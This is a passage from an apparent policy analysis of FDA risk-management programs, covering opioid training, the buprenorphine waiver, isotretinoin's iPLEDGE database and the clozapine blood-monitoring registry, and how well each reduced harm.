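The 2012 REMS for long-acting opioids such as OxyContin covered far more patients and required much less of doctors. Manufacturers paid independent organizations to offer courses based on messages written by the FDA, but doctors could prescribe the drugs without taking a course.

Most prescribers didn't take an opioid REMS course. Two years after the courses began, 37,512 prescribers had completed the training, against a target of 80,000. After four years the total was 88,316, against a target of 192,000. That equaled about 28 percent of the 320,000 people who had prescribed these drugs in a single year before the program. Manufacturers said that many other opioid courses had become available and that prescribers couldn't tell which ones belonged to the REMS.

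The program's stated goal was to reduce addiction, overdose and death. Manufacturers reported that both prescribing and these harms had declined, but the FDA found that both had been falling since before the program began. States were also expanding their prescription monitoring databases, and new prescribing standards were appearing. The FDA could not separate the effect of the courses from other causes, and the HHS Office of Inspector General accepted that this was difficult. But it faulted the agency for slow reviews. Manufacturers once had only five weeks between receiving the FDA's criticisms and submitting their next assessment, so they repeated the methods the FDA had just rejected.

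To show that a program prevented harm, evaluators need to estimate what would have happened without it. A national program that starts everywhere on one day leaves no similar group of doctors or patients outside the program for comparison. Comparing doctors who took a voluntary course with those who didn't is a poor substitute, because the volunteers may already have been more careful. The FDA could have created a comparison group by introducing the training in randomly chosen states first. Researchers can also test a single requirement, as in a trial of the patient agreement for the abortion drug mifepristone.

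Injury reports can't make up for missing evidence if they lack basic details themselves. Manufacturers linked 291 deaths to fast-acting fentanyl but could classify only 4 percent as involving an unapproved use, because in more than half the cases they didn't know why the patient was taking the drug. The FDA also found that rates of abuse, adjusted for the number of prescriptions, had risen after the fentanyl program began, but later realized that the underlying figures were inflated.

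In 2018 the FDA extended the opioid training program to short-acting opioids and changed its goal from reducing harm to educating health professionals. The new goal is easier to measure, but a program can meet it without preventing any overdoses. In December 2020 the agency was still holding a workshop on how to evaluate the program's effects, according to a statement republished by HSToday.

The FDA's advisers had voted almost unanimously in 2016 to make the training mandatory, and the inspector general recommended the same in 2020. The FDA refused, arguing that a mandate would need a restrictive system like the fentanyl program on a much larger scale, which could make it harder for patients to get pain treatment. Congress took a simpler approach in December 2022 by requiring eight hours of addiction training for nearly everyone who registers with the DEA to prescribe controlled drugs. The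 same law abolished a much older training requirement for doctors who treated addiction with buprenorphine.

### The buprenorphine waiver

Buprenorphine is an opioid that relieves withdrawal and craving and lowers the risk of a fatal overdose. From 2000, doctors needed a federal waiver to prescribe it for addiction, though they needed no such waiver to prescribe oxycodone for pain. The buprenorphine waiver required eight hours of training and at first limited each doctor to 30 patients. The government later let experienced prescribers treat 100 patients and then, from 2016, as many as 275.

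The patient limits did not constrain most prescribers. Stein and colleagues reported in *JAMA* (2016) that the typical buprenorphine prescriber in the seven states they studied treated only 13 patients a month. Chua and colleagues found in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2024) that in the year after the repeal, more clinicians prescribed buprenorphine but the number of patients receiving it hardly changed.

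The repeal is an imperfect natural experiment because it applied everywhere at once. It also removed less than the full original requirement, because clinicians had been able to treat up to 30 patients without the training since April 2021. One year may also be too short to see the effect.

Still, there are good reasons why removing the waiver would add few patients. The clinicians most willing to treat addiction already had waivers. Others still lacked experience, time or colleagues to consult, and after two decades of special licensing many regarded addiction treatment as work for specialists. Some pharmacies don't stock buprenorphine, partly because they fear that distributors and the DEA will scrutinize larger orders of a controlled drug. Some insurers require approval before they pay for it, and many people with an addiction aren't seeking treatment. A new prescriber may also take over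 patients another clinician was already treating.

In France, by contrast, any doctor could prescribe buprenorphine for addiction without special training from 1995, and overdose deaths fell by 79 percent within about four years. France also expanded methadone treatment and access to clean needles in that period, so the decline can't be attributed to buprenorphine alone. Still, the French experience is a reason not to conclude from the small effect of repealing the American waiver that the waiver had done little harm.

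## Isotretinoin: preventing fetal exposure from SMART to iPLEDGE

The opioid and buprenorphine programs trained doctors and then trusted them to apply it. For isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, the FDA and the manufacturers tried warnings, education and stickers before adopting a central database that blocks a sale if a pregnancy test is missing.

### Who benefits and who is at risk

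The FDA approved isotretinoin, first sold as Accutane, in 1982 for severe acne that antibiotics and other treatments have failed to clear. This acne causes large, inflamed lumps that can leave permanent scars. Most patients need only one course of 15 to 20 weeks, and the improvement often lasts.

Taking isotretinoin during pregnancy, even briefly, can damage the baby's skull, ears, eyes, heart or brain. Lammer and colleagues followed 36 exposed pregnancies for a 1985 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Eight ended in miscarriage, and five of the other 28 babies (about 18 percent) had major malformations, compared with roughly 3 percent of babies in general. Some exposed children also have low intelligence scores, with or without visible defects.

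Isotretinoin clears the patient's skin, but its gravest risk falls on a fetus, which can't consent to it. The patient is also affected, since an exposed pregnancy often means choosing between abortion and a high risk of birth defects. But her informed consent can't settle the matter the way it might for a drug that endangers only the person taking it.

### From warnings to a database

At first the manufacturer, Roche, relied on labels and letters to doctors. In 1988 it started a pregnancy prevention program with educational material, consent forms and advice on pregnancy tests and contraception. Doctors and pharmacists could still prescribe and dispense the drug if they ignored the advice. By 2000 the program's data showed that 36 percent of women of childbearing age had not taken a pregnancy test before treatment, according to FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin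 Products* (2023).

The FDA's advisers recommended registering every patient and doctor and tying each prescription to a pregnancy test. Roche introduced a milder program in 2002, the System to Manage Accutane-Related Teratogenicity (SMART). Doctors put a yellow sticker on each prescription to tell the pharmacist that the patient had received counseling and tested negative. Well over 90 percent of prescriptions soon had the sticker, but about 9 percent of the women whose prescriptions had one said they had not had a pregnancy test.

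iPLEDGE replaced the stickers in March 2006 with one database for all makers' isotretinoin. Before each sale, a pharmacist must get an authorization number from the system, which refuses if the doctor or patient has skipped a step. By 2023 iPLEDGE was the largest REMS, with more than 20,000 doctors, 50,000 pharmacies and 300,000 new patients a year.

The launch of iPLEDGE went badly. Registration was slow, the call center was overwhelmed, and patients who failed to collect the drug within seven days of seeing the doctor had to wait another 23 days. The wait applied even to men until October 2006. A year later the manufacturers limited it to a woman's first prescription.

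### A month of iPLEDGE

Suppose a 22-year-old woman with severe acne wanted isotretinoin in 2019, before some of the rules were loosened during the pandemic. Her doctor, who had to be certified by iPLEDGE, gave her a pregnancy test, explained the risks and enrolled her. For the next 30 days she had to use two approved forms of contraception or abstain from sex. The progestin-only "mini-pill", female condoms and withdrawal did not count.

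She then took a second pregnancy test at a certified laboratory during the first five days of her period. The doctor entered the result and her two methods of contraception in the database, and confirmed that she had been counseled. She logged in separately, answered questions about birth defects and contraception, and entered the methods herself. If her main method didn't match the one the doctor had entered, the system blocked the prescription until they corrected the mismatch.

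A patient who could become pregnant had seven days from giving her pregnancy test sample to collect up to 30 days' supply. If she missed the deadline for her first prescription, she could not take another test until 19 days after the last one, a wait known as the "lockout". The manufacturers say this kept her from starting the drug at her most fertile time. If she missed the deadline for a later prescription, she could take a new test immediately.

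A woman who could become pregnant had to repeat the pregnancy test, counseling, questions and pickup every month. She took a final test a month after treatment ended, because the risk to a fetus lasts that long. A man also had to enroll and see his doctor every month, but he took no tests, answered no questions and had 30 days to collect the drug.

### Whether fewer fetuses were exposed

The database made people follow the steps. In the five reporting periods from March 2017 to December 2021, pharmacies dispensed isotretinoin without authorization at most twice for every 10,000 authorized prescriptions. The second pregnancy test detected at least 516 pregnancies before treatment in the program's first 16 years, according to the *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023) from IPMG, the group of manufacturers that runs iPLEDGE.

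It is much less clear that iPLEDGE reduced fetal exposure compared with SMART. Shin and colleagues (2011) compared the last two years of SMART with the first two of iPLEDGE, using records from Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California. They found 29 fetal exposures in 9,912 courses of treatment. The rate was 3.11 per thousand courses under SMART (about 18 exposures) and 2.67 under iPLEDGE (about 11), a difference that chance could easily explain.

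Later reviews disagree about whether this drop was significant. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* says it was, which must be a mistake with so few exposures. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* correctly says it was not. However, the study doesn't prove that iPLEDGE made no difference, because with 29 exposures only a drop of more than half would have stood out from chance.

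Isotretinoin prescriptions declined after iPLEDGE began, which makes pregnancy rates before and after the program harder to compare. A rate per course adjusts for the smaller number of patients but not for a change in who takes the drug. Women who gave up because of the paperwork may have been more or less careful about contraception than those who persisted. National prescription data show a small rise in contraceptive use among isotretinoin patients just after the launch, but no lasting change.

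The effect may be modest partly because a pregnancy test can keep the drug from patients who are already pregnant but can't prevent them from conceiving during treatment if the test is negative. In the reporting periods from 2017 to 2021, between 62 and 72 percent of the patients who became pregnant conceived while taking isotretinoin. Doctors most often said that the patient had not used two methods of contraception or that contraception had failed.

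The monthly questions did not identify the patients at risk. In 2021 more than 96 percent of patients who became pregnant passed on the first attempt, as did more than 95 percent of those who did not. Both groups evidently knew the danger. Most patients chose abstinence, or birth control pills with condoms, which work only if people use them consistently. Implants and intrauterine devices fail less than 1 percent of the time in typical use. FDA reviewers wrote that a method this reliable would be ideal, but they recommended no change to the contraception rules.

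The program's official figures look better than Kaiser's. FDA reviewers put the rate between 2017 and 2021 at 0.6 to 0.9 pregnancies per thousand patients who could become pregnant and had received at least one authorization. But the registry depends on someone reporting the pregnancy, and a patient who stops treatment and leaves her doctor may never appear in it. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme* gives American rates of 6.5 per thousand in iPLEDGE's first year and 3 to 5 in most years up to 2017. The manufacturers report less than 1 per thousand from 2015, so the two sets of figures differ at least threefold in the years that overlap and can't be measuring the same thing.

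Of 2,720 pregnancy outcomes in the registry, only 124 were live births, and in recent years abortion was the most common outcome. A count of babies with birth defects would therefore miss most of the harm the program is supposed to prevent.

### Countries without a central database

Europe's program, which dates from 2003, has much the same requirements for patients as iPLEDGE, including monthly pregnancy tests and two methods of contraception. Germany also limits each prescription to 30 days' supply and gives patients seven days to fill it. But no central system checks that patients and doctors have followed the rules.

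Reinold, Kollhorst and colleagues (2024), in *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age*, searched insurance claims covering about a fifth of the German population from 2004 to 2019. They found 178 probably exposed pregnancies among 50,936 users, or 3.5 per thousand users. The rate rose as high as 6.7 when they varied their assumptions about doses and allowed for the time the drug takes to leave the body. At least 45 percent of the exposed pregnancies ended in an induced abortion, compared with 4 percent of all pregnancies in the database.

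Canada's program is voluntary and does not monitor compliance. A study of 59,271 female patients in four provinces found 3.1 to 6.2 pregnancies per thousand users during treatment, according to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*. The manufacturers, defending iPLEDGE, cited a much higher rate from the same study, 16 to 24 per thousand. That rate appears to come from a count that followed patients for up to 42 weeks, so it may include some who conceived after they stopped taking the drug.

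The Kaiser rate is the fairest American figure to compare with these because it also comes from medical records rather than voluntary reports. It is 2.67 per thousand courses, slightly lower than the German and Canadian rates, but the studies define exposure differently. French studies found only 0.32 to 0.95 per thousand users. The international evidence is consistent with the database having either a modest benefit or no benefit.

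IPMG also compared iPLEDGE with the general American rate of 45 unintended pregnancies a year per thousand women aged 15 to 44, though it conceded that a direct comparison is impossible. A course of isotretinoin lasts 15 to 20 weeks, and over that period the general rate would be about 13 to 17 per thousand. Even Kaiser's rate is far below that. But people who agree to use two forms of contraception to get acne treatment are not typical, and the pregnancy rate under SMART was nearly as low as under iPLEDGE.

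### Delays and refusals

In each reporting period from 2017 to 2021, iPLEDGE refused authorization about 970,000 to 2.3 million times for patients who could become pregnant. One prescription can be refused several times before it goes through, so the number of patients who had trouble getting the drug was much smaller. The most common reason for refusal was that the patient had not yet answered the monthly questions.

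Women bore more of this burden than men. In the last of those periods, patients who could become pregnant received 51 percent of authorizations but 72 percent of refusals.

Between 15 and 20 percent of patients who could become pregnant missed the first seven-day window and had to wait out the lockout. Some also paid for extra doctor's visits and tests. Starting in March 2017, the program detected 12 pregnancies during these waits. A rough calculation from the enrollment figures suggests that more than 100,000 patients had to wait over the same period, or about 10,000 for each pregnancy found. An immediate second test would probably have found some of the 12 without the wait.

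About half of all enrolled patients could not become pregnant. In the year to February 2023, 72 to 78 percent of refusals to fill their prescriptions happened because the doctor had not recorded the month's counseling in the system, though that counseling was largely about a risk these patients did not face.

There is still a case for enrolling patients who can't become pregnant. Enrollment requires the doctor to establish whether each patient can become pregnant, which a pharmacist can't tell from a name or appearance. The 30-day supply limit also leaves patients fewer spare pills to share with friends or relatives. In each reporting period, between one and eight reported pregnancies involved leftover isotretinoin. These arguments support enrollment and small supplies, but not monthly paperwork.

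### The failed platform change of December 2021

iPLEDGE refuses every sale it can't verify, so a failure of the database can cut off patients who have done everything right. In 2021 the company that ran the system withdrew at fairly short notice. The manufacturers moved the accounts to a new contractor's platform, which opened on December 13. They couldn't transfer the old passwords, because these were encrypted, and many records did not merge properly.

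Patients, doctors and pharmacists couldn't log in. The new platform also removed the software link that pharmacists had used to get authorizations, so they had to use the website or the call center. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported that the website crashed repeatedly and callers often spent hours on hold. The registry for clozapine, an antipsychotic, had failed in a similar way a few weeks earlier.

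The rule change that came with the new platform replaced three patient categories, which separated males from females, with two based only on whether the patient could become pregnant. Dermatologists had wanted this change.

The FDA could not repair the system itself because the manufacturers ran it. The agency proposed two temporary solutions, but the manufacturers said they couldn't introduce either quickly. A month after the launch, according to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, the manufacturers reported that most users had regained access, though much work remained. A manufacturers' survey of doctors found that by the autumn of 2022 satisfaction had returned to about its earlier level, which was only 4.8 out of 7.

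### The March 2023 committee

The failure prompted FDA reviewers to examine every requirement in iPLEDGE. In March 2023 the agency asked a joint meeting of two advisory committees which burdens it could safely reduce, but not whether isotretinoin still needed a REMS.

The manufacturers wanted to keep the lockout and pointed to the 12 pregnancies it had detected. FDA analyst Lindsey Crist called the lockout an extra layer of screening but acknowledged that it caused delays, frustration and costs. Most of the advisers voted against keeping it in its existing form, according to MDedge's *Frustration over iPLEDGE evident at FDA meeting*.

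Most committee members also voted to end the monthly record of counseling for patients who could not become pregnant. The manufacturers had proposed a record every 120 days instead. Megha Tollefson, a dermatologist on the committee, argued that most doctors already noted the counseling in their own files and didn't need to enter it again.

Whether to keep allowing home pregnancy tests was a harder question. The FDA had allowed them since 2020 because of the pandemic, and the number of reported pregnancies had stayed stable. Home tests spared patients a trip to the laboratory, and they must meet the same accuracy standards as clinic tests.

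But FDA reviewers recommended against continuing them, because patients can falsify the results. At one large institution, 15.7 percent of 89 patients using home tests had falsified results. Elsewhere, some patients had sent their doctors stock pictures from the internet, reused a photograph of an old test, or edited a photograph. The sample is small, and most of these patients were probably avoiding a chore rather than hiding a pregnancy, but the rate of deception is still high for a check that is partly in the patient's own interest.

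Pregnancy reports could not show whether home testing carried a higher risk. In the reporting period that ended in December 2021, 66 of the patients who became pregnant said they had used a home test, but nobody knew how many other patients had used one. The total number of pregnancies was stable, which is mildly reassuring but does not rule out a small increase in risk.

The committee favored keeping home tests, according to Citeline's *iPLEDGE REMS*. Members also asked the manufacturers for more data on racial and ethnic disparities and on why so few patients took part in the pregnancy registry. For 95 of the 184 pregnancies in the same reporting period, the manufacturers had no interview data on what had gone wrong.

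### The rules approved in February 2026

In November 2023, the FDA ordered changes that went further than it had seemed willing to go before the advisory panel meeting, according to Pink Sheet's *Isotretinoin REMS Modifications Show How Advisory Panel Can Push FDA*. It approved the manufacturers' revised program on February 9, 2026.

| Step | Earlier rule | Rule approved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before treatment | Second test at a certified laboratory | Both tests in a medical setting, such as a doctor's office |
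| Tests during and after treatment | Certified laboratory | At home, if the doctor permits it |
| First pickup missed | New test no sooner than 19 days after the last one | New test immediately, in a medical setting |
| Counseling record for patients who cannot become pregnant | Every month | At enrollment only |
| Pickup deadline for patients who cannot become pregnant | 30 days | None |
| Pregnancy registry | Records exposure, causes and outcomes | No longer has to record outcomes |

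Pregnancy tests before the first dose must still be supervised, because they can prevent exposure altogether. Later tests can only shorten an exposure, so the FDA accepted a weaker check for convenience. Doctors who allow home tests must have procedures to prevent patients from misreading or falsifying them.

According to *Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15* (2026), from the community pharmacists' group NCPA, all patients must still enroll, and pharmacies may still dispense no more than a 30-day supply at a time, with no refills and a new authorization each time.

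The new rules were due to start on August 8, 2026. In *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November* (2026), FDA postponed the start to November 15 to allow more testing of the system and avoid interrupting treatment, a sensible precaution given what happened in 2021. The notice and the pharmacists' bulletin both predate November 15, so neither can confirm that the rules took effect then.

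The date made little practical difference for home testing, because the FDA had said it would keep tolerating home tests during treatment until the new rules applied. It made no such exception for the 19-day lockout, which patients who missed their first pickup still faced more than three years after the committee voted against it.

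## Clozapine: blood-test registries and their removal in 2025

Clozapine is an antipsychotic that can wipe out the white blood cells that fight infection. Under the original rule, "no blood, no drug", patients who missed a blood test could not get their next supply. The FDA ended the clozapine program within seven months of a committee's vote, whereas it eased iPLEDGE but kept it.

### Benefits and dangers

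Roughly a third of people with schizophrenia keep having symptoms such as hallucinations and delusions after trying at least two drugs. Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for them. The trial that led to its approval compared it with chlorpromazine, an older antipsychotic, in 268 patients for whom several other drugs had failed (Worst Pills, Best Pills, *Elimination of the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Clozapine*, 2025). After six weeks, 30 percent of the clozapine group had responded, compared with 4 percent of the chlorpromazine group.

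Clozapine also reduces suicidal behavior. In a trial of 956 people at high risk of suicide, 24 percent of those on clozapine attempted suicide or needed hospital care to prevent an attempt within two years, compared with 32 percent of those on olanzapine, a newer antipsychotic.

Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, formerly called agranulocytosis, in which the blood has fewer than 500 neutrophils per microliter. Neutrophils are the white cells that fight bacteria, and the normal count is at least 1,500. Clozapine went on sale in Finland in 1975, and within six months 17 patients had developed the condition and 8 had died (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*). Several countries withdrew the drug, and the United States did not approve it until 1989.

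Clozapine can also cause seizures, inflammation of the heart and severe constipation. The registry did not address bowel obstruction or pneumonia, which are the most common causes of death among people taking the drug, according to ASCP, a society of specialists in psychiatric drugs.

### No blood, no drug

The 1989 label required a white cell count before treatment, every week during it, and for four weeks after it ended. Doctors, pharmacists and patients had to enroll in a registry run by the manufacturer, which at first sold the drug only with the blood monitoring. Pharmacists could dispense only a limited supply, so patients soon had to come back with a new test result.

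Patients whose counts fell far enough could never take clozapine again. As generic versions appeared, their makers set up their own registries, and by 2008 there were six. Patients, doctors and pharmacies had to enroll separately for each company's product. But all six registries shared a national list of barred patients, which each company had to check before enrolling anyone.

In 1997 the original manufacturer, Novartis, analyzed the records of 96,821 American patients. Severe neutropenia occurred at a rate of 8.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years in the first six months of treatment (a patient-year is one patient taking the drug for one year). After three and a half years the rate was 0.2, still roughly 30 to 70 times that of the general population. The FDA's advisers recommended making the tests optional after the first year. The agency kept the tests mandatory, but in 1998 it reduced them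 to every two weeks after six months of treatment, and in 2005 to every four weeks after a year.

### The 2015 merger

In September 2015 the FDA replaced the six registries with a single REMS and relaxed the cut-offs, which it now considered outdated and too strict. All counts in this table are per microliter.

| Rule | 1989 | 2015, most patients | 2015, naturally low counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells counted | All white cells, and granulocytes (mostly neutrophils) | Neutrophils | Neutrophils |
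| Minimum to start | 3,500 white cells | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Interrupt treatment | Below 3,000 white cells or 1,500 granulocytes | Below 1,000 | Below 500 |
| Retreatment | Never, after a count below 2,000 white cells or 1,000 granulocytes | Allowed even after severe neutropenia, if the doctor judges the benefits greater | Same |

The last column is for people with benign ethnic neutropenia, a harmless, inherited tendency to have low neutrophil counts. Between 20 and 50 percent of people of African descent have it, so the old cut-offs had kept many Black patients off the drug. By May 2024 doctors had registered only 2,198 of about 154,000 enrolled patients as having the condition, which suggests they often overlooked the allowance for it.

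The manufacturers had to merge the records of 50,000 prescribers, 28,000 pharmacies and 90,000 patients, and faults in the data and the website interrupted many patients' treatment. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52 percent of patients would be denied clozapine if the system required a current blood count.

The FDA therefore never enforced that requirement. Strictly speaking, "no blood, no drug" ended in 2016, almost a decade before the REMS did. From then on, the system checked only that the patient was enrolled and that the latest count on file, however old, was acceptable or the doctor had chosen to continue treatment. From 2019 it also checked that the doctor and pharmacy were certified.

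### The failure of November 2021

In 2021 the manufacturers changed contractors and found so many duplicate and incomplete records that every doctor, pharmacy and patient had to enroll again. The new system opened on November 15. Three days later, a letter posted by APNA (2021), a psychiatric nurses' association, described telephone waits of 4 to 7.5 hours and fax lines that were busy all day. Some pharmacies had decided to stop dispensing clozapine after one failed attempt to get through.

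Delays in getting clozapine are dangerous because psychosis can return quickly when a patient stops taking it. After a gap, the doctor has to restart it at a lower dose.

On November 19 the FDA suspended the central checks. Pharmacists could dispense clozapine without the program's authorization, and wholesalers could ship it without confirming that a pharmacy had enrolled, according to Citeline's *Clozapine REMS Program Paused After Problems With Re-Certification*. The following March, the American Psychiatric Association's *What APA Is Doing for You* (2022) reported that some doctors had nevertheless stopped prescribing the drug. The FDA never resumed enforcement.

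Many doctors and pharmacies kept using the system anyway, and the FDA estimated that about 65 percent of outpatients were still taking part in 2024. Pharmacists could also make exceptions when a patient's paperwork was missing but a recent blood count was acceptable. These exceptions kept 64,208 patients supplied between 2021 and May 2024, according to FDA (2024). The number of people getting clozapine from outpatient pharmacies rose from about 130,000 in 2020 to 147,000 in 2023. The failure therefore did not reduce use for long, though annual totals don't show how many patients missed a week or two.

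The registry's data also got worse. The form asked for neutrophils per microliter, but some users entered the count in thousands, so a healthy count of 8,000 became 8. In about a year the registry recorded 5,467 patients with severe neutropenia, though it had never recorded more than 241 in any earlier reporting period. Doctors reported harm from neutropenia in 319 patients in one period and 390 in the next, but the manufacturers obtained outcomes for only seven of them. The FDA could not judge the program from its own records, so it turned to other sources.

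### Three sets of studies

The FDA considered the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) study the most reliable, because the VA runs its own hospitals and clinics and has nearly complete test results. The study covered 6,488 people who started clozapine between 1999 and 2023. During their first course of treatment, 32 of them developed severe neutropenia. About 0.4 percent of all patients did so within a year. Two deaths were probably due to the drug.

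| Time on clozapine | Severe cases per 1,000 patient-years | Recommended testing |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | 9.6 | Weekly |
| Months 4 to 6 | 4.1 | Weekly |
| Months 7 to 9 | 3.6 | Every two weeks |
| Months 10 to 12 | 0 | Every two weeks |
| Years 2 to 5 | About 1 | Monthly |
| Years 6 to 8 | 1.9 | Monthly |

The later rates are based on few cases. Chemotherapy, another cancer or a laboratory error probably explained 7 of the 32. Most of the patients were men. VA doctors often stopped clozapine after a mild fall in the count. This is more cautious than the label advises and may have prevented some severe cases.

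Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used insurance claims to compare 16,873 people starting clozapine with the same number of similar people starting olanzapine. In the first six months, the rate of hospital admissions mainly for neutropenia was 2.2 per 1,000 patient-years on clozapine and 0.2 on olanzapine. The clozapine group had only 12 such admissions, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, but other evidence also suggests that the risk is higher on clozapine.

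The Brigham team also found that only 63 percent of 62,003 courses of clozapine had a neutrophil test in the month before they began. In the first six months, the typical patient had 2.1 tests every 30 days, about half the number the label called for. By the second year, testing was close to the monthly schedule.

The third set of studies used Sentinel, the FDA's system for analyzing insurers' records, and covered about 207,000 courses of treatment from 2010 to April 2023. Testing fell short here too, and it declined over time. Among patients starting clozapine after at least six months without it, the typical number of tests per month early in treatment dropped from 3.8 before the 2015 merger to 3.1 after 2019. Insurance claims miss tests that a hospital does not bill separately, so true testing rates were probably higher.

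In a smaller Sentinel analysis with complete test results, 6 of 2,223 courses led to severe neutropenia within six months, a rate of 8 per 1,000 patient-years. That is close to the VA's figure, though about half of those patients had cancer or were receiving chemotherapy.

The Sentinel trend is probably the best clue to how much testing depended on the registry. Testing fell by less than a fifth between a period when the separate registries were operating and one in which the FDA suspended most checks. The second period also included the pandemic, which had led the FDA to relax testing rules, so the loss of enforcement may explain only part of the decline. The FDA concluded that it did not know how the REMS affected testing.

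### How many tests find one case

Suppose 1,000 people start clozapine and all have a weekly test for 18 weeks, the period of greatest risk. That makes 18,000 tests. At the VA rates of 9.6 cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years for the first 13 weeks and 4.1 for the next five, roughly 2.8 people would develop it, or one for every 6,400 tests.

Testing 1,000 patients monthly takes 12,000 tests a year. After two years of treatment, the VA's rate is about one case a year per 1,000 patients, or one per 12,000 tests. Novartis's larger study found lower long-term rates, which imply one case per 30,000 to 60,000 tests.

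The overall result in Japan was similar. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* reports 84 cases of severe neutropenia among 8,263 patients who had 764,180 blood tests, or about one case per 9,100 tests.

These figures understate the value of early testing, because they leave out patients whose doctors noticed a mild fall in their blood counts and stopped the drug in time. They probably overstate the value of monthly testing, because some patients' counts in the Sentinel data collapsed within a week or two, and a monthly test can easily miss a fall that fast.

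### The vote and the removal

On November 19, 2024, two FDA advisory committees met jointly and heard from 29 speakers in the public session, including patients and relatives. The committees considered whether safe use of clozapine required doctors to record blood counts in the REMS and pharmacies to verify them, and whether it required the REMS to educate health professionals. The members voted 14 to 1 against both requirements.

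According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), most committee members trusted doctors to follow the label, as they already do with cancer drugs and other medicines that need monitoring but have no REMS. Some expected doctors to skip tests but thought a missed test less harmful than untreated schizophrenia. Others worried that the REMS had drawn attention away from clozapine's other dangers. Psychiatric News (2024) reported that Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the panel, called the program's approach "punitive and technocratic".

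Doctors who prescribed clozapine were less hostile to the program. In a Brigham survey of 196 of them, 68 percent said the benefits of the blood-testing requirements outweighed the drawbacks, although 60 percent reported frequent delays. But the survey left out doctors who had stopped prescribing clozapine, and only 30 percent of the doctors invited replied.

Walter Dunn cast the only vote in favor of each requirement, according to Healio (2024). He suggested keeping a simpler REMS for the first 18 weeks of treatment and letting pharmacies dispense without a recorded count if a patient could not otherwise get the drug.

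The FDA sided with the majority and announced on February 24, 2025, that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the program or report blood counts (FDA, *Information on Clozapine*, 2025). It formally removed the REMS on June 13. FDA (2025) says that the risk remains and doctors should keep testing on the schedule in the label, but that the label and a new leaflet for patients are enough to manage the risk.

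### Prescribing and testing since the removal

Preusch and colleagues examined the electronic records of 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder from January 2024 to May 2026. New clozapine prescriptions rose from an average of 9.9 per 10,000 patients a month before March 2025 to 15.0 afterward. The monthly rate climbed gradually rather than jumping when the FDA made its announcement, and it reached 26.5 in April 2026.

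However, the average number of new clozapine patients fell from 154 a month to 140. The rate rose only because the number of patients in the records who could have started the drug fell faster. If the patients who remained in the records were sicker or saw doctors more often, the rate could have risen without any change in how doctors prescribed. The study also had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that the removal increased access.

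Removing the REMS will probably have a modest effect, because the blood tests are still a burden and many doctors have little experience with clozapine or fear its other side effects. Preusch and colleagues cite a survey of 155 psychiatric nurses with advanced training, in which only 20.5 percent said they were likely to prescribe clozapine now that the REMS was gone.

The study did not measure testing, neutropenia or deaths. Some doctors are likely to test less, because specialists now advise that they can. ASCP recommends following the label for at least the first year if feasible. After that, doctors may consider testing less often, and after two years they may consider stopping. European regulators already allow annual tests after two years without neutropenia. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, a 2025 review, cites a large study in which patients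 tested every three months after the first year fared no worse than those tested monthly.

In Iceland, guidelines recommend weekly tests for the first 18 weeks, but nobody enforces them. Only 12 of 83 patients had tests that often and 7 had none, according to *Neutropenia and agranulocytosis during treatment of schizophrenia with clozapine versus other antipsychotics*. American doctors may do better because they have been in the habit of testing for decades, but Iceland's experience is a reason not to assume that a recommendation will work as well as a requirement.

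A rise in American deaths from severe neutropenia would be hard to detect. In *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, the European Clozapine Task Force, a group of specialists, cites one such death per 7,700 clozapine users. At that rate, about 19 of the 148,000 Americans who took the drug in 2023 would eventually die this way. Even if that number doubled, the extra deaths would be spread over years and might not stand out in voluntary reports.

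### Whether the registry kept deaths low

The FDA justified the removal partly by the small number of deaths in its studies, but the registry may have kept that number small. Of the 112 cases of severe neutropenia known worldwide by the end of 1986, before routine testing, 35 percent were fatal. By August 1997, with weekly tests, about 3 percent of 585 cases had been fatal. The FDA concluded that testing had reduced deaths, and most of the patients in its studies started clozapine while some form of registry was operating.

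The Brigham data also offer some support for testing. Patients who had a blood test before starting clozapine were later admitted to hospital for neutropenia less than half as often as those who did not. But the difference could be due to chance, and doctors who test beforehand may be more careful in other ways.

Defenders of the removal reply that the tests can save lives without the database, because a doctor can order a blood count and act on it without reporting it to anyone. Pharmacies had not needed to see a current count in the REMS since 2015, or to check anything in it since November 2021, and the FDA's reviewers found few deaths from neutropenia in that time. The point is fair but weaker than it sounds, because most patients were still in the program and their doctors may have expected enforcement to return.

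The European task force questions the value of the tests. It cites an analysis of 108 studies, covering 448,647 clozapine users, in which severe neutropenia was as common before monitoring began in 1990 as afterward. But tests could save lives without making the condition rarer, if they let doctors treat it before an infection develops. The fall in the death rate does not prove that they do, because doctors also became better at treating neutropenia, and the early figures came from reported cases, among which deaths were probably overrepresented.

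The strongest argument for removing the registry is that more people might then get clozapine. About 5 percent of people with schizophrenia die by suicide, and the FDA estimates that only 12 to 18 percent of those with the treatment-resistant form take the drug. If the removal brought clozapine to many more of them, the lives saved could easily exceed the deaths from missed tests. So far, the prescribing data do not show such an increase.

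Dunn's compromise would have kept the checks for the first 18 weeks of treatment, when testing finds the most cases. Judging by the numbers of new and existing patients in Preusch and colleagues' data, about one clozapine patient in 15 is in that period, so nearly all patients would have avoided the paperwork. But pharmacies would still have needed certification and a working database to know which patients to check, and the burden would have fallen on new patients, the group the FDA most wanted to reach. The evidence for ending the checks after the first year was strong, but in ending them for the first 18 weeks the FDA was relying mainly on doctors' habits.

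## Mifepristone: restrictions under political dispute

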